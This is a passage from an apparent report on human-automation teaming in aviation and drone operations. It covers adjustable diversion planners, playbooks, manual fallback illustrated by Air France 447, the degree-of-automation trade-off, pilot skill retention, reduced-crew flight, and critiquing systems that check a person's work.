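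4. The operator can accept the top airport, look at others, or move the sliders and run the planner again.
5. When the operator and the pilot agree on an airport, the operator sends the new route to the aircraft and the pilot asks air traffic control to approve it.

In the example, the planner ranked Cheyenne first because it had a trauma center three nautical miles from the airport. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma center was farther from the runway. An operator who thought landing soon mattered more could increase the weight for distance or arrival time.

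The simplest way to combine ratings is to multiply each one by its weight and add up the results. Suppose the planner does this with three factors, each rated from 0 to 10. All the numbers are invented.

| Factor | Cheyenne | Denver | Preset weight | Adjusted weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical care near the airport | 9 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Early arrival | 5 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Fuel left on landing | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
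| Total with preset weights | 66 | 61 | | |
| Total with adjusted weights | 81 | 85 | | |

With the preset weights, Cheyenne scores 5 × 9 + 3 × 5 + 1 × 6 = 66 and Denver scores 61. Doubling the weight for early arrival from 3 to 6 puts Denver ahead, 85 to 81. The order changes when that weight passes about 4.7, so an operator who moved the slider only to 4 would still see Cheyenne at the top.

Displaying the weights also lets the operator see why an airport ranked first. Battiste and colleagues quote a user of an earlier version who "was not always sure what the tool was prioritizing" and so relied more on personal judgment.

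### What six operators did with the sliders

Brandt and colleagues tested the ground station with four dispatchers and two airline pilots. After about three and a half hours of training, each participant worked through two scenarios, one with the new "teaming" features and one without. Participants had the plays and the ranked airports both times. The teaming features added the table of factors, the sliders and an electronic checklist in place of the paper one.

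After each scenario, the participants rated their confidence in the diversions and their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 9:

| Rating | With features | Without | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence in the diversions they chose | 7.83 | 6.33 | 0.01 |
| Confidence in the diversions the planner recommended | 6.67 | 5.33 | 0.17 |
| The recommended diversions were acceptable | 6.67 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
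| Would rely on the planner in a very hard, hurried task | 8.00 | 7.33 | 0.24 |
| Would rely on the planner without hesitation | 5.67 | 5.17 | 0.41 |

All five averages were higher with the features, but only the first difference was statistically significant. With six participants, the study could easily have missed real differences in the others.

These ratings don't measure whether operators recover from bad advice. Someone who accepts a poor diversion without noticing the problem will also report feeling confident. If the features raise confidence equally for good and bad diversions, they could make a bad one harder to catch.

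The participants also agreed that the weights improved the planner's ability to handle unusual situations (7.83 out of 9). The scenarios didn't test this opinion. NASA had scripted the events and written the 13 plays to address them, so no event fell outside the prepared cases.

The researchers published the behavioral results separately. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, by Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, reports that operators averaged 101 seconds per flight plan change with the features and 64 seconds without them (p = 0.026). The operators nevertheless rated their workload lower with the features. Strybel and colleagues ask whether the extra time led to better diversions but do not answer the question.

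Cameras on the displays showed that operators looked at the planner for 54 seconds per change with the features and 28 seconds without them. They looked at other displays, such as flight instruments and airport charts, for about 10 seconds with the features and 16 without (p = 0.06). Strybel and colleagues had suggested that time on the other displays might indicate how much an operator was verifying the recommendation. If so, the features may have led operators to study the planner's figures more and check them against other sources less. That would do more harm than good when the planner has left something out. The shorter time on other displays could also be harmless, because the new table already contained some of what operators would otherwise have looked up.

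How often operators moved the sliders depended on the event:

| Event | Operators who changed a weight | Weights changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fire in a lavatory | 5 of 6 | Distance |
| Bad weather at the destination | 2 of 6 | Distance, arrival time |
| Fire in a wheel well | 1 of 6 | Arrival time |
| Medical emergency | 1 of 6 | Distance, arrival time |

When five out of six people change the same weight, the preset is probably wrong. Presumably they wanted a closer airport than the play's weights favored. A record of slider movements is therefore an easy way to find plays that fit badly, and NASA could correct the preset so that the next operator doesn't have to. This method finds only the misfits that operators notice, and a fire on board is hard to overlook. The single change in the medical emergency could mean that those presets were good, or that most operators didn't question them.

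NASA later put the tools on a tablet in the cockpit and tested them with 12 airline pilots. According to Battiste and colleagues, the pilots preferred having the teaming features, but their ratings of situation awareness, workload and trust did not differ with or without them.

### Other plans that users could adjust

Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa tested a playbook for a single-pilot airliner, in which the pilot could call plays and modify them together with the automation. The 20 pilots in the test preferred the playbook for working with the automation, and in interviews they stressed the importance of human-like communication. It is unclear from the abstract whether any event lay outside the plays, so this preference is not evidence that pilots can repair a play that fits badly.

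An experiment at MIT came closer to testing tailoring, because the goals changed while people were working. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues asked 30 students and researchers to supervise four simulated uncrewed vehicles. The vehicles searched an area for targets, tracked them and, with permission, destroyed hostile ones. An automated planner assigned the tasks by scoring possible schedules on five quantities: area covered, searches the operator had requested, targets tracked, hostile targets destroyed and fuel efficiency.

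Ten participants used a planner with fixed priorities. Another ten could select one of the five quantities as the top priority, and the last ten could tick any combination of them. In one of the two missions, new orders arrived every five minutes. For example, the operator first had to explore as much of the area as possible without destroying anything, and 15 minutes later had to destroy all hostile targets.

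Overall mission performance did not differ significantly between the three versions. The group with checkboxes gave the highest ratings of their own performance and confidence, so such ratings may not be a reliable measure of results. They also answered questions about the mission more accurately than the other groups, so the checkboxes may have helped them keep track of what was happening.

The single-choice version had clearer effects, both good and bad. Its users found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when searching was the only priority. But three of its ten users destroyed a target while their orders forbade it, and none of the 20 people in the other groups did. If the versions were equally safe, all three people who made this mistake would come from the single-choice group only about 3% of the time. Single-choice users changed the priority an average of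 28 times per 20-minute mission, compared with 12 times for checkbox users. Clare and colleagues suspect that this frequent switching made mistakes more likely.

The changing orders could make a planner's current settings wrong, but the five quantities could express every order. There was no checkbox for keeping the vehicles away from a village, for instance, but no order required that. The researchers had chosen the quantities because they matched the measures of performance. Even so, one participant with checkboxes wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

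Clare and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned missions for several uncrewed aircraft. The participants gave their highest ratings to the version of the planning aid that let them change the weights of five factors, but the best plans, judged by mission time and target value, came from a version without that option. Adjusting the weights may have made the plans worse. However, the participants also said they had considered things such as risk, so they may have been pursuing sensible goals that the two measures left out.

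NASA's more recent work applies plays to drones that map wildfires. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues asked ten drone pilots to supervise four aircraft in a simulator. The pilots could preview, modify and run three plays. One sent drones back to base, another landed them immediately at a prepared site, and the third gave one drone's remaining route to another drone. In half the trials, a software assistant displayed the level of risk and recommended a play when the risk became moderate.

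In one scenario, a drone's battery drained too quickly. All ten pilots executed a play when they had the assistant, but only two did without it, and most of the others failed to notice the problem. If the assistant had no effect, the chance that all eight pilots who behaved differently would change in the same direction would be under 1%. When falling visibility affected all four drones, five pilots acted without the assistant and ten with it.

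The plays covered both events, and the recommended plays were suitable. Nine of the ten pilots followed the recommendations in both scenarios, and half executed the first play without previewing it. Skipping the preview was efficient here, but a pilot who does so is unlikely to notice that a play needs changing. Dulchinos and colleagues left more complicated situations, such as low visibility combined with battery drain, for later development. The study therefore provides good evidence that an assistant can prompt people to call a prepared plan, but little evidence about whether they can adapt one.

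### What changing the weights cannot do

Sliders and checkboxes let users rebalance the criteria already in a model but not add a missing one, so Diverter's users could not make it account for passenger connections. Smith and colleagues counted this limitation among Diverter's major drawbacks.

Palmer's *Inflight Replanning for Diversions* lists "schedule constraints" and passenger comfort among the factors that the Diverter project identified for choosing a destination, along with safety, airfield facilities and economy. The prototype included only some of the planned functions, so the developers may have dropped passenger connections when they simplified the system. NASA also planned to test how Diverter responded to changed weights and to inaccurate or incomplete data. The ground-station study would have benefited from a similar test.

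A small invented example shows why weights cannot make up for a missing criterion. A flight with 150 passengers can divert to airport A or airport B, and the planner rates both on three factors:

| Factor | Airport A | Airport B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weather | 8 | 7 |
| Runway | 9 | 9 |
| Fuel left on landing | 7 | 6 |
| Passengers who can still make their connections (not in the model) | 10 | 120 |

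A's total exceeds B's by the weight for weather plus the weight for fuel. Weights can't be negative, so the dispatcher can't make B rank first with any setting of the sliders, even if the connections make B the better choice.

If B had a longer runway, the dispatcher could move it to the top by giving runways more weight. But that would also raise the ranking of a third airport with an even longer runway and no onward flights. If the dispatcher forgot to reset the slider, the distorted weight would affect the next diversion too.

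Weighting can also rule out a good compromise between factors the model includes. Suppose one airport scores 9 for medical care and 2 for early arrival, another scores 2 and 9, and a third scores 5 on both. With equal weights, the totals are 5.5, 5.5 and 5. Shifting the weights in either direction raises the total of one of the first two airports and leaves the third at 5, so the third never ranks first, although an operator might reasonably prefer an airport that is acceptable on both factors.

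The operator makes the final decision and can choose B even if the planner doesn't rank it first, and NASA's planner rates other airports on request. This helps an operator who has already thought of the connections, but the sliders don't prompt anyone else to think of them. A table with six adjustable factors may also look more complete than a bare recommendation. In the Hamburg experiment, most of the pilots who received recommendations overlooked the traffic despite a general warning.

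Preset weights may also influence the person who adjusts them. Clare and colleagues used on/off choices instead of numerical weights to avoid anchoring. NASA's sliders started at values the designers had chosen. An operator might move a slider in the right direction but stop before the ranking changed, as in the Cheyenne example, and conclude the original recommendation was robust.

### Adding constraints, criteria and steps

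Users have more control if they can set limits as well as weights. A limit removes every option that fails it, however well it scores on everything else. If the operator required a score of at least 4 for both medical care and early arrival, only the compromise airport would remain.

Layton and colleagues suggest adding limits to their program for the latest arrival time or the number of passengers making connections. This would fix the specific omission in Diverter, but designers would have to foresee the need and supply the connection data. Limits can also produce a worse route, as they did on the flight to San Antonio.

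A more general solution would be an empty row that users fill in. In the example with airports A and B, the dispatcher could add "connections" and rate A 1 and B 8. If every weight were 1, A's total would rise from 24 to 25 and B's from 22 to 30, so B would come first. The designers would not need to have anticipated connections. But the dispatcher would have to rate every airport. At 20 seconds each, ten airports would take more than three minutes, and the ratings would be only as good as the dispatcher's knowledge.

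Airlines could do some of this work before an emergency. Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues (2001), in *Policy as an Interaction Method for Decision Support Systems*, based a diversion aid on "policies", which are general statements of a goal and its priority that people make in advance. An airline might decide that protecting the last connection of the evening matters more than saving fuel, so dispatchers would have less to adjust during a storm. But a policy has the same weakness as a play, because someone has to think of the goal beforehand.

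Adjusting the ranking doesn't help when the procedure itself is wrong. An operator may need to insert a step, skip one or take a task back from the automation. The checklists in NASA's study didn't allow for this, though Brandt and colleagues were working on versions with branch points and different levels of automation. Removing a step can cause problems if a later step depends on it. Airbus left two steps out of its merged engine checklist, even though its engineers had far more time than an operator has in an emergency.

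Operators have time to tailor a play or plan in some situations but not in others. In the ground-station study, operators took about 37 seconds longer per flight plan change with the teaming features, which adds up to less than four minutes over six diversions in a 50-minute scenario. On US Airways 1549, a 101-second replanning process would have taken almost half of the time between the bird strike and the landing on the river.

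More flexible plays are also harder to test. NASA's planner had six sliders. If each had only three positions, a play would have 729 possible settings, and 13 plays would have 9,477. Many would produce the same ranking, but designers could not check them all for harmful results. The MIT planner's checkboxes had 32 combinations, so a careful team could test each one.

Training also takes time. Participants in NASA's study needed three and a half hours to learn a system whose steps they couldn't edit. Operators would also have to practice on plays with the wrong presets, because someone who trains only on plays that fit never has to work out what to change.

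## Returning to manual control when no play fits

When no setting of a play can provide what a situation needs, the operator can return to manual control, dropping the play and directing the aircraft or other vehicle step by step. The great advantage of manual control is that designers don't have to foresee the situation. But for this to work, the operator has to notice that the play doesn't fit, have enough time left, know what the vehicle is doing, and be in practice at controlling it.

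Failing to meet any one of these four demands can spoil the recovery. Suppose, as an invented example, that an operator meets each demand 90% of the time and that the demands are independent. The operator then meets all four about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If lack of practice cuts the last figure to 50%, the total falls to about 36%. The demands are not actually independent, since an operator who is confused about the situation also needs more time.

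The misfit is hard to notice when the automation gives few signs of what it is doing. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) describes aviation cases in which crews had an incomplete picture because information about the autoflight system did not reach them. This can happen whether the automation breaks down or works as designed.

Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. On Aeroflot Nord flight 821, which crashed near Perm in Russia in 2008, the autopilot compensated for uneven thrust from the two engines. When it disengaged, the pilots took over an aircraft that tended to roll. Paying closer attention might help, but attention is limited. In *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, which draws lessons from aviation for drivers of partly automated cars, Casner and Hutchins (2019) note that working with automation sometimes strained pilots' attention,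 often because the automation introduced distractions.

### Air France 447

A handover to manual control can go wrong even when the pilots are warned. On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings became unreliable, and the autopilot disconnected with an audible warning.

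The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The Airbus A330 climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, which means that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. French accident investigators reconstructed the sequence from the flight recorders:

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins |
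| About 1 minute | The last of the blocked airspeed readings recovers |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the ocean |

The crew noticed the disconnection at once. They also had time at first, because the aircraft was flying steadily and the procedure for unreliable airspeed is essentially to hold a known nose angle and engine power.

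The crew lacked an accurate picture of the situation. No message on their screens identified the conflicting airspeed readings as the reason for the disconnection. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. It later stopped because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the data behind the warning. When the pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning could come back.

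The copilots had also never trained for unreliable airspeed or hand flying at high altitude. Crews have little chance to practice hand flying there in normal service, because the rules for closely spaced cruising altitudes generally require automatic altitude control.

Other Airbus crews had met the same icing fault and flown on safely, so the accident does not show that manual fallback usually fails. But this crew learned from the warning only that they had to fly the aircraft, and they had to work out why themselves. A message that the airspeed readings disagreed would have given them a better start.

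### Drone operators without a suitable play

Miller, Tyler Shaw, Raja Parasuraman and others researched what happens when drone operators have no suitable play, in work for the US Army. They called this a non-optimal play environment. Their taxonomy covers situations where no play exists for the needed behavior and situations where the available plays fit badly.

The danger of a convincing wrong plan arises mainly when a play exists but doesn't suit the situation. The operator can call it, see the drones start to move, and believe that the problem is under control. If no play exists for the task, the operator has little choice but to do it by hand.

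The group thought operators who were used to good plays might stop checking them, expect them to work in every situation, follow them despite evidence against them, or lose practice at manual control. It explored some of these possibilities in three experiments.

In a study with three simulated drones, participants worked at three levels of delegation, from manual control to plays that directed several drones at once. The researchers varied how often tasks came up. They also introduced an unexpected event that the higher levels of automation handled badly, so participants had to take manual control.

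Participants responded to this event fastest when they had the highest-level plays and could revert to manual control. They also did best on the ordinary tasks under these conditions, at both levels of workload. If relying on plays had made people complacent, the group with the most powerful plays should have been the slowest to respond.

Earlier research also favored giving operators both plays and manual control. In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance* (2005), participants directed up to eight simulated robots in games of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. They used plays, manual control, or both. Opponents probably acted at times in ways that the plays didn't suit, although the experiments were not mainly about recovering from such cases.

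### Why the drone result looks better than the flight-planning result

In the flight-planning experiments, the most automated version seems to have made it harder to recover from a bad recommendation. In the drone study, however, recovery was fastest with the highest-level plays, possibly because the event was easy to notice and the automation didn't suggest a convincing wrong response.

The researchers measured recovery by response time, which fits this explanation. Only people who respond have a response time, so most participants probably noticed the event. The pilots who accepted the route through the gap between two storms had no comparable cue, because nothing on the screen showed that the forecast might be wrong.

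Participants in the drone study also chose when to call a play, whereas the automatic version of the flight planner proposed a complete route before the pilot asked for one. A drone operator who has to pick a play by name first thinks about what the situation needs, and may then realize that no play on the list is suitable.

Other experiments provide a rough test, because they differ in how conspicuous the problem was and whether the aid offered a plausible wrong plan:

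| Situation | Problem easy to notice? | Plausible wrong plan on offer? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three drones, event that the plays didn't suit | Probably | Probably not | Fastest response with plays and manual control |
| Flight to San Antonio, automatic version | No | Yes | 4 of 10 pilots accepted the bad route |
| Diversion from Hamburg, with recommendations | No | Yes | 6 of 8 pilots overlooked the traffic |
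| Drone with a failing battery, no assistant | No | No | 2 of 10 pilots acted |

The failing battery shows that an inconspicuous event can defeat people even when a suitable play is available and no advice misleads them.

This comparison supports the explanation but can't establish it, because the tasks, participants and measures all differed, and none of these experiments combined an obvious problem with a convincing wrong plan. US Airways 1549 came close to that combination. The loss of thrust was unmistakable, and the crew had a checklist that looked right but was designed for a much higher altitude. The captain departed from the checklist's order where it mattered most, but one crew's response is limited evidence. Air France 447 shows that a conspicuous handover isn't enough by itself, even if no aid proposes a wrong plan.

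The good result with drones has at least two other possible explanations. Participants had probably practiced manual control shortly before the test, so they had no time to lose the skill. The plays may also have left them more attention to spare, which would help them notice an unexpected event.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by using the same drones and plays throughout. Half of the participants would face an obvious event and half a subtle one. Within each half, only some would have a tempting but unsuitable play on their list. If the good result came mainly from spare attention, plays should help in all four groups. If it depended on an easy event, plays should help less, or even hurt, when participants face a subtle event and have a tempting play.

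### Spare attention and unanswered messages

NASA compared plays with manual control in a related experiment. Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, recruited six pairs of young men who played video games at least ten hours a week. Each pair shared three or five simulated drones, with one partner watching a building entrance in a city and the other a suburban road.

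The participants had to mark civilian vehicles, track military ones, fire on any that became armed, and answer chat messages. In manual mode, they directed each drone and its camera themselves. In another mode, they had three plays, for watching a place, following a road, and preparing an attack. All three fitted the tasks well.

| Measure | Manual | Plays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in attacking armed vehicles | 56% | 60% |
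| Time to attack in the city | 65 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Accuracy in marking civilian vehicles | 58% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 55% |
| Time to answer a message | 28 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Overall score | 62% | 66% |

The differences in attack accuracy and overall score were not statistically significant. Participants who had just trained in manual control were thus about as accurate at the most important task without plays, although in the city they took twice as long. Manual control is a usable fallback under these conditions if the operator can spare the extra half minute.

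The results for spare attention are mixed. Participants with plays marked more civilian vehicles, a lower-priority task, so the plays may have freed some of their attention. But they answered fewer messages, and Fern and colleagues suggest that they may have focused too narrowly on the camera views. The difference was about half a message out of only six in each eight-minute session.

Even so, an operator might learn from a colleague's message that a play no longer suits the situation. A system that helps operators with the tasks on the main display could make them slower to hear about a task it doesn't cover. The experiment had no such event, so it can't show whether this would have happened.

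Fern and colleagues say the benefit of plays depends on how well the plays suit the work. They expect a small set of plays to fit poorly when tasks change often, and consider it critical that operators can easily modify the plays. Their results therefore complement the three-drone study but don't repeat its test.

### Does more automation make recovery worse?

A common view is that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves routine work but makes recovery harder when something fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". The group had found support for the effect in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

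A program has a higher degree of automation if it takes over later stages of a task or does more of the work within a stage. During a flight diversion, for example, a program with a low degree might only collect weather reports. More automated programs might also estimate fuel and arrival times, choose an airport, or send the new route to the aircraft.

For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation and by the results people achieved with them. They then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A value of +1 means that the results always rose with the degree of automation, −1 that they always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent relationship. The averages were:

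| Measure | Average rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Routine performance | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | −0.24 |

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The figures fit the lumberjack effect, but the evidence on recovery comes from only nine experiments, five of which had a negative correlation. The method also counted every statistically insignificant difference as a tie, which could hide real effects in small experiments.

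The researchers found a much stronger pattern in six experiments where the automation went from analyzing information to choosing an action. The average correlation with recovery in these experiments was −0.90. However, according to the individual results, only two of the six measured recovery from a breakdown, so the average is much less reliable than it looks. The researchers recommended keeping people involved in choosing actions if recovery is a serious concern.

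This advice fits the results of the flight-planning experiments. But the meta-analysis measured how well people recovered from a complete breakdown, after which they had to do the task by hand. In the flight-planning experiments, the program still seemed to be working when it recommended the bad route between the storms. Someone may be good at taking over after a breakdown but poor at noticing a bad recommendation, or the reverse.

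The size of the effect matters for deciding how much to automate. Take the earlier example of a planner that saves 5 minutes on an ordinary flight, loses 95 on an ill-fitting one, and breaks even when 5% of flights are a bad fit. Suppose that a more automated version saves 8 minutes but loses 300. (All of these figures are invented.)

The extra automation saves another 3 minutes on each ordinary flight but loses another 205 minutes on each ill-fitting one. It saves time overall only if the share of ill-fitting flights is below 3/208, or about 1.4%. If the share is between 1.4% and 5%, the airline should choose the simpler planner. If more automation did not make recovery worse, the loss on each ill-fitting flight would remain at 95 minutes, and the more automated planner would always be the better choice.

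#### The nuclear plant experiment

Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used students, and many of the tasks were simple. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the prediction with eight crews of licensed professionals in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant, which reproduces the control room and the plant's behavior. The crews carried out a procedure using software that had one manual version and three increasingly automated ones.

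The crews first tested the plant's pressure relief valves, and one stuck open. The software could not continue because the valve had to be closed first. The operators were supposed to solve this by closing a separate block valve. Later, a disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the relief system back into use, so the crews had to deal with the stuck valve again.

The degree of automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex workplaces.

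Wickens and colleagues object that the valve failed but the software did not. Software that helps people follow a procedure could well improve their response to a plant fault, but this would be little evidence of what happens when the software itself gives wrong instructions or stops working. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the software could not continue past the stuck valve. Even a critic who shared most of the other objections accepted that the event was representative of many automation failures.

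The stuck valve is a relevant test of brittleness because the software's next step did not allow for it, and people had to find the solution. But the software visibly stopped, so the experiment tested a mismatch that the crews could see. It did not test how the same crews would have responded to software that kept giving plausible but wrong instructions.

The disagreement about situation awareness is harder to dismiss. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. Similarly, a pilot on Air France 447 could know airspeed was important without knowing which reading to trust.

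Jamieson and Skraaning wanted to avoid interrupting the crews with questions. They based their questionnaire on earlier work that tracked whether operators looked at the important parts of the displays. That eye-tracking measure agreed moderately well with an established test of situation awareness. This is a sensible reason for using the questionnaire, but it doesn't show that the operators knew the current state of the plant.

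Eight crews could also be too few to reveal a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore added data from two more scenarios in the same series and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70), which makes a large effect less likely.

Wickens and colleagues also note that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the whole trade-off. The operators reported more difficulty staying involved as automation increased, which Jamieson and Skraaning think could reflect unfamiliarity with the new software. Their caution is reasonable because people's ratings of their own performance have been a poor guide in other experiments, but the ratings are still a reason to keep looking for an effect.

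A test with 20 experienced air traffic controllers also leaves the question open. When a program for detecting conflicts between aircraft worked properly, the controllers did better with it than without it (p = 0.01). When it was unreliable, they tended to do better without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

The lumberjack effect seems plausible as a tendency, particularly when software takes over the choice of action, but it is not reliable enough to predict what will happen with a particular system and crew. A moderate amount of help can also reduce performance. In the NASA drone experiment, a third mode offered tools for managing the cameras but left participants to direct the drones. Their accuracy in attacking armed vehicles fell to 32%, well below the accuracy with manual control or plays. Fern and colleagues think it was less obvious how to use these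 tools.

#### What counts as a failure

Part of this dispute is over what researchers should call an automation failure. Jamieson and Skraaning base their skepticism on about twenty years of studies in realistic simulators, where several problems can develop at once. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argue that a definition can be too narrow or too broad to explain how people respond, and they use three aviation events to challenge the narrow definition.

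If "failure" means only a crash or a wrong output, software that works correctly outside its designed cases hasn't failed, even though it gives the operator no useful help. If "failure" means any bad outcome, the term covers so many situations that the results of experiments on one may barely apply to another.

A review of research on automated driving suggests that experiments cover only a small part of this range. The reviewers examined 164 studies and sorted 93 failure events into Skraaning and Jamieson's categories. In 82 of these events, the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode of operation, and many studies used similar scenarios in which the driver had to take over. Only two studies used what Skraaning and Jamieson call systemic failures, a category that includes automation working as intended outside the conditions it was designed for.

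### Keeping the skills for manual control

Someone who rarely takes over may eventually lose the ability to do it well. Casner and three colleagues tested this in a 2014 study. They asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation, and questioned them about what they were thinking as they flew.

The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even when they said they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without a map display, some lost track of the aircraft's position. They also struggled to decide which navigation step came next and to recognize failed instruments.

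Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. Inattention may not have caused the problems, since weaker pilots might also be more easily distracted. But the correlation suggests that following the flight closely could preserve some skills even when the autopilot is on.

Requiring pilots to fly by hand more often may miss the skills that need the most practice. A pilot can hold a heading and altitude by hand while the map still shows where the aircraft is and the computer shows what comes next. An exercise could instead remove the map or give the pilot a false instrument reading. The equivalent for a ground station operator would be planning a diversion without the ranked list of airports.

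Practice also has to prepare people for problems in an unfamiliar form, which the pilots in Casner's earlier study of emergencies struggled with. In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested a way to do this by teaching 20 pilots to handle control problems in a simulated aircraft largely unfamiliar to them. Ten practiced with predictable, unchanging scenarios and ten with less predictable, more varied ones.

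The pilots who trained with varied scenarios took longer to identify failures during training, but in a later surprise test they understood the problem better and performed better than the others. The groups did not differ significantly in how surprised they were or in their performance on two control tests. This suggests that varied training helped the pilots recognize and understand the problem, and did not simply make them less startled.

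An instructor who judged the two programs by performance during training could easily have chosen the worse one. The study was small, though, and it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, which matters because pilots normally return to the simulator only after months of ordinary flying.

Varied training also needs a good supply of problems. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) propose a way to classify automation errors that could help in designing training scenarios. They compare the automation's work with three kinds of human behavior: practiced skills, following rules, and reasoning from knowledge when no rule applies. Manual fallback often requires the last kind. A pilot with no suitable procedure has to work out what the aircraft is doing and how it will respond if the controls move.

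Training can let people practice recognizing that a procedure has stopped making sense, even though it can't include every unforeseen event any more than a playbook can. Exercises could include some plays that operators should abandon altogether. Operators would also need to practice keeping a good play, because someone who has learned to distrust all of them will waste time and make avoidable mistakes.

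### Flying with fewer pilots

Reduced-crew flight would rely more on manual fallback and leave fewer people to carry it out. In a study published in 2017, NASA and the FAA had pilots fly normal flights and deal with system failures in a realistic motion simulator, either as a full two-pilot crew or with less help from a second pilot.

Pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload than two-pilot crews and rated safety and performance as significantly worse. Pilots still overcame the failures in every crew arrangement. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose failures they knew about, and the pilots were awake and ready for a test.

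In 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reported the findings of a research project on flights with only one pilot and flights on which one pilot would be alone at the controls during the cruise while the other rested. The project found that, with current cockpit designs, there was not enough evidence that the arrangement with a resting pilot would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The concerns included fatigue, pilot incapacitation, the loss of cross-checking, and the time a resting pilot needs to become fully alert after waking.

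Air France 447 illustrates the last two concerns. Two pilots were at the controls when the autopilot disconnected, and they still failed to correct each other's understanding of the situation. The captain returned after 97 seconds, when the aircraft had already stalled. If only one pilot had been at the controls while the other rested, that pilot would have had to handle those 97 seconds alone. A better warning might have made that possible, but the resting pilot could also have had trouble helping so soon after waking.

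A ground operator would not necessarily replace the missing pilot. Suppose one operator follows 30 aircraft, each of which needs manual help for 20 minutes once in 100 flying hours. While the operator is helping one aircraft, the other 29 generate an average of 29 × (1/100) × (1/3) = 0.097 new requests. If the problems are independent, the chance that at least one other aircraft needs help during that time is about 9%.

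These figures are invented, and the assumption of independence is optimistic because a storm or a closed airport can make the same play unsuitable for many flights at once. The ground operator would then have to direct several aircraft by hand while every other operator was busy with the same disruption. An airline could keep spare staff for this, but each additional person would reduce the savings from removing pilots from the cockpit.

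US rules still require at least two pilots on airline flights. NASA's ground station could also provide extra help to a full crew. If a play failed, the two pilots could take over without waiting for the ground operator to finish with another aircraft.

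## Letting people make the plan and the computer check it

Manual control removes the computer's bad advice, but also its help. Critiquing keeps some of that help by reversing the usual roles, so that a person proposes the solution and the computer checks it for errors. A spelling checker, for example, can find a misspelled word in a letter without being able to write the letter.

Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, uses the term "critic" for a program that checks a person's solution. A program that recommends solutions needs only a description of the problem, while a critic also needs the user's answer, which can be partial or complete. A critic must also have some model of good performance, a list of errors to look for, and a way to detect them and notify the user. Irandoust lists critics for tasks including anesthesia, kitchen design and placing antennas on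 military ships.

### How a critic checks someone's work

Blood banks provide a simple example. Before a transfusion, a technologist has to find out whether the patient's blood contains antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. The technologist mixes the patient's plasma with several samples of red cells and watches which ones react. The technologist knows which antigens (markers on the surface of the cells) each sample carries. A sample normally reacts if the patient has an antibody to one of its antigens. Here is a simplified, invented test:

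| Sample | Antigen K | Antigen E | Antigen S | Reacted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Sample 2 carries E and S but didn't react, so the technologist can normally rule out antibodies to both. That leaves K, which is present in both samples that reacted. Now suppose the technologist rules out K by mistake. A critic could handle the error like this:

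1. The technologist crosses K off a list on the screen.
2. The critic looks for a sample that carries K and did not react, since that would justify crossing it off.
3. It finds none, so it displays a warning and the reason for it.
4. The technologist either puts K back on the list or keeps the decision.

If the technologist had crossed off E instead, the critic would have found sample 2 and displayed nothing.

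Irandoust calls this analytical critiquing because the program applies rules to the user's work without solving the problem itself. A comparative critic first works out its own solution, then warns the user where the two solutions differ.

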